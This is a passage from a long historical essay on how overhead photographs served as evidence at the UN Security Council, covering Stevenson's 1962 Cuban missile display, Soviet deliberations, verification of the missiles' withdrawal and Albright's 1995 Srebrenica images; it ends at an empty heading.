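Stevenson also showed a site for intermediate-range missiles at Guanajay, which he likewise placed south-west of Havana. He again began with a map and a late-August photograph that showed no military activity. A large photograph from about six weeks later showed heavy construction, including a concrete bunker between each of two pairs of launch pads, thick walls to protect vehicles from the rocket blast, and scars in the ground where crews had buried cables. Another building had a heavy arch and, he said, "may well be intended" to store nuclear warheads.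 A closer view showed a pair of launch pads, a control building and fuel tanks.

These pictures showed no missile, and American reconnaissance never found one of this type in Cuba. Delegates could see extensive concrete work, but to conclude that it was for a missile with twice the range of the others, they had to accept that NPIC's interpreters knew what such sites looked like in the Soviet Union. Stevenson said that the installation was unfinished and that no warheads were visible. His yes-or-no question had been less careful, because it asked about "medium and intermediate range missiles and sites" together. An honest Soviet answer would have confirmed the medium-range missiles and both types of site but denied the intermediate-range missiles.

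Stevenson then turned from missiles to bombers, in a passage that is missing from the English transcript but appears in the UN Security Council's Russian record. The photograph showed an airfield near San Julián, in western Cuba, with 22 crates made to carry the fuselages of Soviet IL-28 bombers. Crews had unpacked four of the fuselages and partly assembled one aircraft. Stevenson said that the bombers had a radius of about 750 miles and could carry nuclear weapons. He also pointed out an anti-aircraft missile site at the airfield.

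A half-built aircraft is much easier to recognise than a missile under canvas, as de Gaulle had found with his reading glass. Four open crates and an aircraft beside them made it reasonable to suppose that the closed crates also held aircraft, but the photographs could not prove it.

The last two photographs showed another medium-range site at a larger scale than the rest. One showed three of its four launch positions, and the other showed details of two of them. Until then Stevenson had told the delegates what the interpreters had found, but now he said that "even an eye untrained in photographic interpretation" could see the buildings where crews checked the missiles, a missile trailer, the trucks that moved missiles to the pads, the erectors, the fuel tankers and the control vans.

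### Which aircraft took the pictures

Stevenson did not say what kind of aircraft had taken any of the photographs, but for most of them it can be inferred from the dates. The pictures of the missile sites came from U-2s until 23 October, when Navy jets made the first low-level flights over the sites, low enough to photograph individual vehicles and men. The August pictures, the San Cristóbal pair from the previous week and the large view of Guanajay must therefore have come from U-2s. The San Julián picture probably did too. Stevenson gave no date for it, but Kent had shown de Gaulle pictures of crated IL-28s on 22 October, before the low-level flights began.

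The final pair may well have come from the low-level flights. The larger scale is not enough to prove it, because a technician can enlarge any negative, but the amount of detail Stevenson claimed for an untrained eye is better evidence. From 70,000 feet a missile trailer was about three resolvable details wide. A camera with a six-inch lens at 1,000 feet gives a scale of

0.5 / 1,000 = 1 / 2,000,

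which is nearly twelve times larger than the U-2's, despite the much shorter lens. A missile 20 metres long would make a mark of ten millimetres on the film, where the U-2's film had less than one. At that size a hose or a truck's cab is visible, and a layman's judgement begins to be worth something.

Delegates could judge only some of the exhibits for themselves, and Stevenson showed those last. If he had started with them, he would have lost the story of missiles filling the countryside, which was his answer to those who asked why Washington had not waited. He finished by saying that the photographs would be in the Trusteeship Council's room after the meeting, where one of his aides would explain them in as much detail as anyone wanted.

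### Zorin's reply

Zorin called on Ghana, but Quaison-Sackey asked to speak at the end. Riad spoke instead, and did not mention the photographs. He welcomed the two leaders' replies to U Thant, called the moment historic and suggested closing the meeting so that the parties could talk. Zorin then gave the answer he had promised.

On the missiles, Zorin read out the TASS statement of 11 September, which said that the Soviet Union had no need to move its means of retaliation to another country, "for example Cuba". He said that this was the answer. He added that Stevenson himself had told the Council that Gromyko, in his talk with Kennedy, had denied that such weapons were in Cuba, and he asked what more Stevenson wanted. Zorin still did not say in his own words that there were no Soviet missiles in Cuba. He may not have known about them, since Moscow had told few of its diplomats.

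Zorin said Stevenson had used the same method in April 1961, when he held up a picture of a bomber with Cuban markings that turned out to be the CIA's work. Zorin gave the date and the committee, told the members to check the transcript, and read from Time's account of the deception. "What, then, are all your photographs worth?" he asked. He said that someone who had lied once would not be believed a second time, so the Soviet delegation did not intend to examine the photographs.

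This was Zorin's best argument, because the facts were right and Stevenson could not dispute them. It gave the delegates good reason not to take Stevenson's word, but much less reason to refuse to look at the new photographs, since reporters had helped to expose the 1961 fraud by inspecting the bomber. If the new pictures were forgeries, the Soviet Union was better placed than anyone to say what was wrong with them, because it knew what its missiles looked like and had people in Cuba.

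Zorin again drew on Lippmann, arguing that serious evidence should be given to the accused government through diplomatic channels. He said Stevenson had instead used the Council for a "show", a word the Russian record prints in English. He said he had thought better of Stevenson personally and was sorry to have been wrong. Finally, he called the blockade an act of war and said that the pictures were a distraction from it, and that he would not help divert the Council by discussing them.

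Stevenson spoke for one minute in reply. He agreed that the Soviet Union did not need missiles in Cuba, but said the question was whether it had them there, "and that question remains unanswered". He ignored Zorin's remarks about 1961. On the photographs' authenticity, he asked whether the Soviet Union would get the Cuban representative to let a UN team visit the sites. He said the Americans could direct the team to them very quickly.

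Stevenson's proposal that a UN team visit the photographed sites answered the charge of forgery better than another photograph could have, because the team would not have had to trust him, the CIA or the photo interpreters. Cuba was unlikely to accept, as García Incháustegui had rejected UN observers on Tuesday. Still, it would have been reckless for Stevenson to propose the visit if he knew the photographs were false. Zorin did not take up the proposal.

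### An adjournment without a vote

Stevenson had ended by saying that "our job is not to score debating points" but to save the peace. Quaison-Sackey agreed about saving the peace and supported Riad's motion to adjourn. He did not say whether he now had the incontrovertible proof he had asked for on Wednesday. Schweitzer said he had been about to propose an adjournment himself when the president first called on him. Nobody objected, and Zorin closed the meeting at 7:25 p.m.

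The Council did not vote on the American, Soviet or neutral draft. The United Nations' table *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1962* lists no outcome for the meeting. The next entry is for 30 November, when the members discussed the appointment of a Secretary-General. They did not resume the debate on Cuba that year. On 30 October, the day before his month as president ended, Zorin gave the customary breakfast for the heads of delegation, and Stevenson attended (Kuznetsov and Zorin, 1962, *Telegram from Soviet Deputy Foreign Minister Kuznetsov and Ambassador to the UN*).

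Zorin cabled his account of the meeting to Moscow that night. In *Telegram from the Soviet representative to the United Nations, Valerian Zorin* (1962), he described Stevenson's speech as essentially defensive. He wrote that the Soviet delegation had "ridiculed" the photographs, which he said American intelligence had fabricated, and that Stevenson's attempt to turn the Council into "a tribune for base propaganda" had "met no support from other members". He also reported that many African and Asian representatives had come up to say how important Khrushchev's message to U Thant was.

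Zorin's claim about support is literally true. After the display, the only speakers besides Stevenson and Zorin were Riad, Quaison-Sackey and Schweitzer, and none of them mentioned the pictures. But Zorin left out that none of them supported the charge of forgery either. Britain, France, Venezuela and China, which had taken the American side on Tuesday and Wednesday, did not speak on Thursday. Their silence is weak evidence that the display failed to convince them, because by then almost everyone in the room wanted to start negotiations, and commenting on the photographs would have prolonged the quarrel. Anyone in Moscow who read only Zorin's cable would not have known that the exhibits included maps, dates and named places, or that Stevenson had offered to let the UN inspect them.

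### The audience outside the room

Stevenson had appealed to the "court of world opinion", and part of that public could watch the meeting live on television. According to *Unsung Mediator*, Kennedy watched the broadcast. His aide Kenneth O'Donnell later remembered him as surprised and delighted by Stevenson's performance.

The display probably did not change many American minds about the missiles. A Gallup poll taken just after Kennedy's speech had already found that more than four in five of those who knew about the quarantine supported it. Kennedy's approval rating rose by more than ten points between October and November, but the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles in between, and nobody can separate the effect of the televised exchange from the effect of that agreement. The newspapers Zorin quoted on Thursday went to press before the display, and even Kennedy's critics in them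 complained about secrecy and diplomacy and took it for granted that the missiles existed.

The exchange improved Stevenson's standing, at least for a while. Many people in Washington had thought him too mild for the job, and viewers had now seen him corner a Soviet ambassador. But in December the Saturday Evening Post quoted an unnamed official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich", because he had privately suggested offering concessions over American bases in return for the missiles' removal. The remark caused a public row, and the White House had to defend him.

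Later audiences have mostly seen or heard the exchange in extracts. The film log for the United Nations' *Security Council 1025th Meeting* (2019) lists an edited clip that includes "hell freezes over". The log gives its length as 35, apparently in feet of 16-millimetre film, which would run for about a minute. The sound recording published with Stevenson's English transcript is longer, but it too omits his closing offer of a UN inspection, and the transcript does not translate Zorin's two long speeches. Someone who knows the meeting only from these sources would know about the question, the evasion and the photographs, but not about Zorin's argument concerning April 1961 or the Council's adjournment without a decision.

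The television play *The Missiles of October* (1974) and the film *Thirteen Days* (2000) both dramatized the confrontation. In early 2003, as Secretary of State Colin Powell prepared to present American intelligence on Iraq to the Security Council, reporters and officials discussed whether to expect an "Adlai Stevenson moment". By then the phrase meant a public display of secret evidence clear enough to end an argument.

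## The Soviet response and the proof that the missiles had gone

Soviet leaders learned on 22 October that the Americans had discovered the missiles in Cuba and that Kennedy meant to act. Khrushchev began turning ships back the next day. By 25 October, some hours before Stevenson showed the photographs to the Security Council, Khrushchev had told his colleagues that the missiles might have to go. After he publicly agreed to remove them, Washington had to prove that none were left.

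### Moscow before the display, 22–25 October

The Presidium, the small committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party, met at ten in the evening Moscow time on 22 October, four hours before Kennedy's speech, because Soviet officials had heard that he was about to make an announcement on Cuba. A party official, Vladimir Malin, took brief notes, which are translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 60* (1962). The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, guessed that the speech was an election stunt. Khrushchev was gloomier, saying that the aim had been to "intimidate and restrain" the United States over Cuba, not to start a war. He called it tragic that the Americans could attack and Soviet forces would respond. The members discussed letting Soviet troops use short-range nuclear weapons against an American landing, but Malinovsky advised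 them to wait.

The text of the speech arrived about an hour before Kennedy went on air. When the Presidium met again on Tuesday morning, it ordered most of the ships carrying arms to turn back. It made an exception for the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was close enough to reach a Cuban port before the quarantine began. The ship carried 24 one-megaton warheads for the intermediate-range missiles and 44 smaller ones for short-range cruise missiles. The intermediate-range missiles themselves were on ships farther out, which turned back.

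Kennedy had revealed the discovery and announced the quarantine in the same speech, so the timing of the order does not show which of the two prompted it. But the Presidium sorted the ships by whether they could arrive before the American navy was in place, which suggests it was responding to the quarantine.

Khrushchev called the American measures a serious threat to peace in *Chairman Khrushchev's Letter to President Kennedy, October 23, 1962*. The next day, in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 24, 1962*, he accused Kennedy of presenting an ultimatum, denied that the OAS had any authority to support it, and said he could not tell Soviet captains to obey the American navy. By then many of the captains had been ordered to turn back. An American photograph taken that day, published by the National Security Archive (2002), shows the *Poltava* heading home with launch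 rings for intermediate-range missiles on its trucks.

On the same day Khrushchev admitted to an American, William Knox, that the missiles existed. Knox, the president of Westinghouse's international company, was in Moscow negotiating a trade deal when the Kremlin telephoned to invite him over. Time reported that the conversation lasted three hours and that Knox had not asked for it, so Khrushchev probably expected him to pass it on. Two days later Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, summarised Knox's account in *Memorandum from Hilsman to Rusk, October 26*. According to Hilsman, Khrushchev spent half an hour on the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, then said that the Soviet Union had ballistic missiles in Cuba with both conventional and nuclear warheads. (The memorandum says that the Soviet Union "had no" such weapons, but this must be a slip for "now",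 because Khrushchev went on to explain who controlled them.) He said that the Cubans were too temperamental to be given the missiles and that only he could order their use. He added that if the Americans doubted him, they could attack Cuba and find out.

Zorin called the American evidence fake on Thursday, a day after Khrushchev had confirmed its main point. Stevenson almost certainly did not know about Khrushchev's confirmation, because Hilsman did not write his memorandum until Friday.

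Two officials took notes when the Presidium met again on 25 October. Aleksei Serov's notes, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), are the fuller. Khrushchev said that the Americans wanted the missile installations dismantled and that "perhaps this will need to be done". He insisted this was "not capitulation", because "if we fire, they will also fire". In return, the Americans would have to promise not to attack Cuba. He considered withdrawing the medium-range missiles and leaving the other types. Malin's notes, in the same archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), add that Khrushchev was prepared to let UN inspectors verify the dismantling. Everyone agreed with him.

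Neither set of notes gives the hour of the Presidium session, but it must have come before the display. The Presidium also approved a short reply accepting U Thant's proposal at that session, and Stevenson mentioned the reported acceptance in his opening speech that afternoon in New York. The Security Council sat from eleven on Thursday night until 2:25 on Friday morning, Moscow time. Khrushchev had therefore decided to exchange the missiles for a pledge before any delegate saw the photographs on the easel. The US government did not know this. On the same day Hilsman told Rusk, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (Hilsman)* (1962), that the Soviet Union was still trying to end the quarantine while keeping the missiles.

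### After the display, 26–28 October

A messenger brought Khrushchev's next letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 on Friday afternoon, about fourteen hours after the Council adjourned. In the letter, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev warned that he and Kennedy were pulling on a rope in which Kennedy had tied "the knot of war". He still denied that the weapons were offensive, comparing them to a cannon, which is defensive until an army gathers behind it, but added, "let us not quarrel now". If the United States promised not to invade Cuba or support anyone who did, he wrote, Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed there. The question of the weapons "which you call offensive" would then look different, he said, though he did not quite offer to remove them.

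On Saturday Moscow radio broadcast another letter, in which Khrushchev asked for more. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) offered to remove "the means which you regard as offensive" if the United States removed its "analogous means" from Turkey. He proposed that inspectors trusted by the Security Council check both withdrawals on the spot, with the consent of Cuba and Turkey. He wrote of American "missiles" in Britain, Italy and Turkey but never used the word for the weapons in Cuba, though comparing them to the missiles in Turkey made it obvious that they were missiles too.

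That day a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. That evening Kennedy replied to the Friday letter without waiting to settle the question of Turkey. He wrote in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962) that work on the bases must first stop and the weapons be made inoperable "under effective United Nations arrangements".

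The President's brother, Robert Kennedy, asked Dobrynin to see him that night, and they talked alone. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Kennedy began with the loss of the aircraft and said that the military wanted permission to return fire. When Dobrynin brought up the missiles in Turkey, Kennedy said that the President saw no insurmountable difficulty. The greatest problem was "the public discussion of the issue", because announcing a decision to remove them would tear NATO apart (quoted in Awesome Stories' *The Secret Deal*). The United States would remove the missiles after the Soviet Union had dismantled its own, provided that Moscow kept the promise secret and did not put it in writing.

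On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev told the Presidium that Soviet forces had orders to retaliate if attacked, and that "we agree to dismantle the missile installations". Malin's notes (*Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 63*, 1962, Wilson Center Digital Archive) mention Dobrynin's report on Robert Kennedy only when the session continued, after Khrushchev had begun dictating his acceptance. The notes are too brief to prove the order of events, but they suggest that the promise about Turkey made the retreat easier but did not cause it.

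Khrushchev's acceptance went out over the radio before either Kennedy or Castro had received a copy. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, he thanked Kennedy for his "sense of proportion". Realtime1960s' *Cuban Crisis Appears Over as JFK and Khrushchev Reach Agreement* (1962) summarised the public terms that day: the Soviet Union would dismantle the weapons, crate them and take them home under UN verification, and Kennedy would then lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba.

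Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding about Turkey on 30 October but insisted that nobody connect it with Cuba. Kennedy also refused to accept a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned it. According to the National Security Archive, American officials kept denying the deal until January 1989, when President Kennedy's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted it at a conference in Moscow after prodding from Dobrynin.

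### What the Soviet diplomats knew

Robert Kennedy had also visited Dobrynin on the evening of 23 October to complain that the Soviet government had deceived his brother, and both men wrote accounts of the meeting. Both wrote that Dobrynin asked why the President had not confronted Gromyko, and that he distinguished missile sites, which the Americans said they had seen, from missiles, but their accounts differ on what Dobrynin said he knew.

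Robert Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy*, wrote that Dobrynin said there were still no missiles in Cuba as far as he knew, and that he did not believe Gromyko had thought there were any either. Dobrynin (1962) left this out of his own report, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA*. He told Moscow that he had answered a direct question about his information with another question, and had then said that what his government told him was its own business. But he reported Robert Kennedy's conclusion that even the ambassador had not known. Robert Kennedy's version is more likely to be right, because he had little reason to invent an admission of ignorance, and an ambassador would not have wanted his ministry to learn that he had made one.

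Many years later, in *Interview with Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin*, Dobrynin said that Moscow had not told its diplomats, including Zorin and himself, about the missiles. He said their instructions were to answer every question by saying that there were no offensive weapons in Cuba, and to give no details. Dobrynin had an interest in saying this, since it clears him of lying, but his conduct at the time supports his account. He confirmed to Robert Kennedy that in September he had specifically promised that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba that could reach the continental United States. If he had known about the missiles, it would have been safer to give the vague answer in his instructions.

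He was probably wrong about Gromyko. In *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Hershberg writes that Gromyko deceived Kennedy on 18 October.

There is less evidence about what Zorin knew. On 23 October the Presidium approved a directive telling him to protest against American lawlessness, but Malin's notes do not mention any information about missiles in it. If nobody had told him about them by Thursday, he could not have answered Stevenson's question truthfully. By Saturday he was giving U Thant Khrushchev's offer to remove the weapons. Zorin reported to Moscow that day that Stevenson had mistakenly told U Thant that Khrushchev's Friday letter offered to withdraw all the missiles. Zorin was right about the letter's wording, although Khrushchev had by then made the offer in public.

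Moscow sent more senior men to New York to negotiate the details, first Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, and then Anastas Mikoyan, one of Khrushchev's closest colleagues. Khrushchev had proposed sending representatives for talks, so this was not necessarily a judgement on Zorin, who went on working with Kuznetsov. On 1 November Gromyko instructed both of them not to mention Turkey under any circumstances. Zorin's superiors do not seem to have punished him for the confrontation. He remained a deputy foreign minister until 1965, then served for six years as ambassador to France, and the party re-elected him to its Central Committee in 1966.

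### Public humiliation and the risk of war

The best evidence that exposure put pressure on Khrushchev is the Presidium's discussion on 27 October, two days after the display. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he said that the conflict would not end unless the Soviet Union gave the Americans satisfaction and told them "that our R-12 missiles are there", meaning the medium-range missiles. He now thought that the denials were an obstacle to a settlement. Stevenson had made those denials look absurd on television, which may have helped to persuade him.

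But Khrushchev did not mention Stevenson, and he had other reasons to reach this conclusion. He could not bargain over missiles while denying that he had any, and Kennedy had been demanding their removal since Monday. Khrushchev filled his long Friday letter with grievances, including the Bay of Pigs and the American troops sent to Siberia after the Russian Revolution, but he did not mention the photographs or the Security Council. He may not even have seen the meeting as a humiliation, since Zorin had reported that the Soviet delegation had ridiculed the pictures.

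The risk of war better explains the changes in Khrushchev's offers. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, he took Kennedy's latest letter on 24 October as a sign that war was imminent, after American forces had moved to their second-highest state of alert. The next day he proposed giving up the missiles. Hershberg describes a 25 October Soviet embassy cable that passed on gossip from a Washington press club bar that Kennedy had decided to invade Cuba that night or the next. It is unclear how much weight anyone in Moscow gave the cable, but Khrushchev's Friday letter asked only for a promise not to invade. By Saturday he thought the Americans had probably reconsidered an attack, and he added the demand about Turkey, saying that if he got it "we will end up victorious". After Anderson's death and Robert Kennedy's warning, he accepted public terms that left Turkey out.

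Embarrassment at the United Nations would not explain why Khrushchev asked for more on Saturday and less on Sunday, 28 October. Unready missiles do not explain his retreat either, because American analysts reported that Sunday morning that all the medium-range sites were fully operational.

Public humiliation also risked making it harder for Khrushchev to back down. He was plainly sensitive about it. He told his colleagues that withdrawal was neither capitulation nor cowardice, and told Kennedy that the United States would also reject an ultimatum. Hershberg calls the promise not to invade the "fig leaf" that let him swallow his pride. Stevenson had worried about this too. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, he suggested on 21 October that Kennedy offer a summit meeting, and either the neutralisation of Cuba or the return of the American naval base at Guantánamo,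 to make it easier for the Soviet Union to dismantle the missiles, but Kennedy refused.

The clearest case of publicity obstructing a concession was on the American side. Kennedy was willing to remove the missiles from Turkey only if the concession was kept secret, so Khrushchev had to retreat in public without being able to tell anyone what he had received in return. His colleagues removed him from power in 1964. The Moscow Times' *Close Shots* quotes one of them telling an American official, "you will never get away with it again", and connects the remark with the Soviet effort to match American nuclear strength. But that resentment was about the outcome of the crisis, which a quieter Security Council meeting would not have changed.

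Kennedy's speech on 22 October mattered more in Moscow than Stevenson's display, and there is no good evidence that the display hurried or delayed Khrushchev's response.

### Castro refuses inspection

On Thursday Stevenson had challenged Zorin to get Cuba to admit a UN team. By Sunday the Soviet Union had agreed to inspection, but Castro was furious that Khrushchev had settled with Kennedy without consulting him, and he rejected inspectors that day. U Thant travelled to Havana to seek his consent but failed to get it. The Presidium had also discussed asking the Red Cross to look at the ships on their way home.

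American aircraft and ships did most of the checking instead. John Hughes, a Defense Intelligence Agency official, later explained the method in a briefing transcribed in Coleman's *Robert McNamara's Special Briefing on Cuba*. Low-flying aircraft watched crews take apart the nine missile sites. Other aircraft followed the equipment along the roads to the ports to make sure nobody was moving it to a new hiding place. The navy then inspected the missiles on the decks of the departing ships.

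In late October, Soviet crews stretched tarpaulins over the missiles, smeared them with mud or paint to break up the outline, and strung nets above them. In November they carried the missiles home on deck and pulled back the tarpaulins when American destroyers and helicopters came alongside. One missile photographed this way was 60 feet long without its nose cone, and analysts could make out its fins and measure the trench for its cables. The crews' cooperation gave analysts a much better view than they had had of anything in Cuba. But they saw only what the crews chose to show them, so the pictures could prove that particular missiles had left but not that there were no others.

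Between 5 and 9 November, eight ships left Cuba with 42 medium-range missiles. Moscow and Washington then argued about the IL-28 bombers, and on 20 November Khrushchev agreed to remove them. There were also 42 bombers, which left in December on three ships carrying 12, 15 and 15. Crews opened the crates on deck so that the Americans could see the fuselages.

### The briefing of 6 February 1963

Three months later some senators and newspaper columnists were still saying there were missiles in Cuba, often on the word of refugees. Adenauer also had doubts, and in January he complained to de Gaulle that the Americans had failed to get inspectors on the ground. On 6 February McNamara and Hughes responded with a two-hour televised briefing at the State Department. They showed dozens of photographs and charts to try to silence the critics, as Realtime1960s' *Robert S. McNamara Program on Soviet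 Weapons in Cuba* (1963) reported. McNamara said the subject was important enough to justify some risk to American intelligence.

One good photograph could show that some missiles were in Cuba, which was all Stevenson had needed to prove. Hughes had to account for the equipment more fully, because no photograph could show that no missiles remained anywhere on the island. He started with the sites before the build-up, went through the equipment that had appeared there, and followed it out of the country. He then showed the same places in late January, with the launch pads still in pieces. Cubans had even taken away the barracks at one site.

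The audit relied on counting the equipment that the missiles needed. Each of the six medium-range sites had four launch positions, and each position needed an erector, so there should have been 24 erectors. The four sites near San Cristóbal accounted for 16 of these. Hughes's analysts counted 17 leaving through the port of Mariel and supposed that the extra one was a spare. They also counted fuel trailers, launch stands and the vans that carried nose cones. Anyone keeping a usable missile in Cuba would also have had to keep a set of this equipment, leaving several gaps in the count, which would have been harder to hide than one.

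Norris, a Washington Post reporter, identified the weak point in the American count. The Americans had not seen the missiles arrive, he said, so how did they know that only 42 had come? Hughes had explained that the missiles came in the holds of ships with unusually large hatches. He showed the *Poltava* approaching Cuba in September with only trucks visible on deck, riding high in the water as if it carried something bulky but light. The Americans had inferred afterwards that such ships carried missiles, but they could not work out the total from that inference. McNamara answered that photo interpreters had examined every foot of the island several times, found 42 missiles and matched them with their equipment.

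Forty-two was therefore the number of missiles the Americans had found, and they had no independent figure for how many had arrived. Hughes said that a launch position usually had two missiles, one of them for a second shot. At two each, the 24 positions would have had 48 missiles, six more than the number that left. Most likely, some positions never received their second missile, but the photographs alone could not rule out that six missiles were hidden elsewhere.

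Paul Scott, a newspaper columnist, had a more detailed objection. He quoted a naval intelligence report that nobody had seen a bare missile on the ships, and that the navy had photographed only four erectors at sea although 24 had been in Cuba. McNamara said that other pictures accounted for all the major equipment, but did not go through the figures. The erector counts differed partly because they were made in different places. Hughes's 17 were on the dockside at Mariel and came from only four of the six sites. Scott was right that the missiles were not quite bare, since Hughes described one as tightly wrapped in a protective covering under its tarpaulin. The Soviet Union could in principle have faked a missile's shape and length, but it would have had to produce dozens of convincing dummies within days of agreeing to withdraw, while hiding the real missiles from aircraft searching the island.

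### Caves and warheads

The reporter May Craig repeated Senator Everett Dirksen's remark that aircraft could not see into caves. McNamara did not claim that they could, but said the Americans had photographed all the Soviet ships and what came off them, so it was very unlikely that anyone could have unloaded missiles and moved them into caves unseen. This was not convincing for September and October, when Soviet crews had landed 42 missiles while American aircraft were photographing their ships. The missing support equipment was a better argument, because a missile could fit in a cave, but firing it would mean bringing out an erector, fuel trucks and a crew.

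The evidence from ships was stronger for new deliveries. When the *Simferopol* docked at Havana that winter, aircraft photographed it nine times as it unloaded. None of the crates was longer than about 21 feet, so photo interpreters could rule out a medium-range missile without knowing what the crates contained.

The briefing was much better evidence about large missiles than about nuclear weapons in general. Measuring length did not help with nuclear warheads, which are small enough to fit in a van. McNamara said he believed that warheads had reached Cuba, and that the Americans had seen the vehicles carrying them both in Cuba and on the way home. The photographs showed the vehicles, and the Americans inferred the warheads. He and Hughes described the cruise missiles still in Cuba as coastal defences and did not mention nuclear warheads for them, although the *Aleksandrovsk* had carried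 44 cruise missile warheads in October.

When a reporter asked McNamara to confirm that there was "absolutely not one single offensive system" in Cuba, he declined to use those words and said he was satisfied "beyond any reasonable doubt". Another reporter noted that McCone had told a Senate subcommittee that day that only continuing inspection on the ground could give absolute assurance. McNamara replied that aerial photographs were good enough for estimating equipment. Both men could be right, since McNamara was defending a reasonable estimate, not the certainty McCone was talking about.

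Senator Kenneth Keating, one of the loudest critics, had promised to eat his hat if the Defense Department would say that Soviet crews had bulldozed the medium-range sites as they had the others. McNamara said he hoped Keating owned a hat. Apart from Scott and Norris, few reporters challenged the evidence that the missiles had left. Others asked about the 17,000 Soviet troops still in Cuba and why their tanks did not count as offensive weapons. One asked whether bad weather alone explained the gap in the photographs between early September and mid-October. McNamara listed the dates of several flights but did not mention that their routes had avoided the area where the missiles were.

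## Later displays at the Security Council on Srebrenica (1995) and Iraq (2003)

American officials showed overhead photographs to the Security Council again in later crises. On 10 August 1995 Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the United Nations, used eight of them to argue that Bosnian Serb soldiers had murdered prisoners from the town of Srebrenica. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used satellite images to argue that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Investigators later dug up mass graves in Bosnia, but American search teams in Iraq never found the weapons.

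### The football field at Nova Kasaba

In 1993 the Council declared Srebrenica, a mostly Muslim town in eastern Bosnia, a "safe area". Bosnian Serb forces captured it on 11 July 1995 and bused out the women, children and elderly. Many of the men tried to escape through the woods, and on 13 July soldiers captured several thousand of them. By August thousands of men were missing, and the Bosnian Serbs had refused to let the Red Cross look for them.

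Albright showed her photographs in a closed session, so the UN published no transcript. Her spokesman and an unnamed American official described the pictures to reporters. According to The Moscow Times' *Srebrenica Photos Show Alleged Mass Burial Sites*, one showed a large field that the official said soldiers might have used to hold prisoners. Another showed patches of disturbed earth about a kilometre away, with heavy vehicle tracks leading to them. Consider the Source New York's *Bus Convoy, Nova Kasaba, Bosnia and Herzegovina* (1995) describes another image, of white buses travelling to and from a football field where groups of captives have gathered.

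*Endgame* (2015), a document collection from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, dates the released images of Nova Kasaba to 13 and 27 July, although newspapers reported that only a few days separated the "before" and "after" pictures. The pictures showed a crowd and, two weeks later, fresh digging nearby, but not what had happened in between.

Albright also relied on a survivor's account. The man, aged 63, told American investigators that he had been one of 600 prisoners on the football field. He said that soldiers took the men away in groups of 20 to 25 and machine-gunned them, that he survived by lying among the dead, and that bulldozers buried the bodies. The photographs made his account more credible by showing a crowd and digging where he said they had been. His account explained the digging, which could otherwise have been for a trench or an ammunition store.

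Some of the other evidence came from outside Washington. In July a Belgrade television channel, Studio B, had broadcast a few seconds of film from Srebrenica in which a British reporter, Robert Block, saw perhaps 25 bodies piled against a wall marked with bullet holes. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, had begun its own inquiry on 20 July. Its chief investigator, Jean-René Ruez, told Delpla in *The ICTY Investigations* that his team had a list of 1,200 potential witnesses by the end of July.

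### A unanimous vote without access

The Council met in public that evening and passed resolution 1010 by 15 votes to none. It demanded that the Bosnian Serbs let the Red Cross and UN agencies see the people they were holding, and asked the Secretary-General to report by 1 September. Germany had proposed the resolution because thousands of men were missing, not because of the photographs, though its ambassador said that the pictures had "increased our concern", according to the UN Security Council's *3564th Meeting* (1995).

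Several other members mentioned Albright's evidence. None suggested that the pictures were fake, but not all treated the evidence as proof. The Indonesian ambassador said the reports of mass murder had been "confirmed today". The Italian ambassador was horrified but twice added "if confirmed", and called for an international inquiry at the suspected graves. The Russian delegate, whose government was the most sympathetic to the Serbs, said the Council would have to respond if an investigation confirmed the reports.

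Albright said in the public meeting that the victims had been "systematically slaughtered on the instructions of the Bosnian Serb leadership", but the photographs of a field could not show who had given the instructions.

The timing also raised some suspicion. Croatia's army had just driven out a large Serb population, and the Council passed a resolution on this the same day. Cornwell (1995), in *2,700 civilians 'butchered by Serb gunmen'*, predicted that people would ask why Washington had chosen that moment to publicise Serb crimes. The Argentine ambassador complained that treating the two resolutions as a package left a "bitter taste", because one side's violations did not make the other's less serious.

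The Bosnian Serbs ignored the demand for access. After the Secretary-General's report of 30 August, the UN Security Council condemned their refusal to cooperate. The UN (1995) later reported that its staff still had very limited access to the area.

### A reporter with a faxed photograph

David Rohde, a reporter for the Christian Science Monitor, reached Nova Kasaba on 16 August, six days after the display. The Bosnian Serbs had allowed him to visit only two other towns, but they gave him wrong directions and no escort. He had a blurred fax of one of the American photographs. It didn't show the river that ran through the valley, so he spent much of two hours looking in the wrong places before he realised that the river might be just outside the frame.

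Rohde found three areas of fresh digging. Two long bones stuck out of the smallest, one with scraps of blue cloth around it. He thought they were a human femur and tibia, and he later compared what he remembered with animal bones at a veterinary school in Belgrade. Nearby he found a school diploma awarded to a Muslim boy from a village near Srebrenica, and notes from a meeting held inside the safe area that March. His articles, reprinted by USHMM, gave the first physical evidence from someone who did not work for the American government. He had needed the government's photograph to find the place, but the bones and papers were evidence independent of it. He could not tell how many people were buried there or how they had died.

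### What the exhumations found

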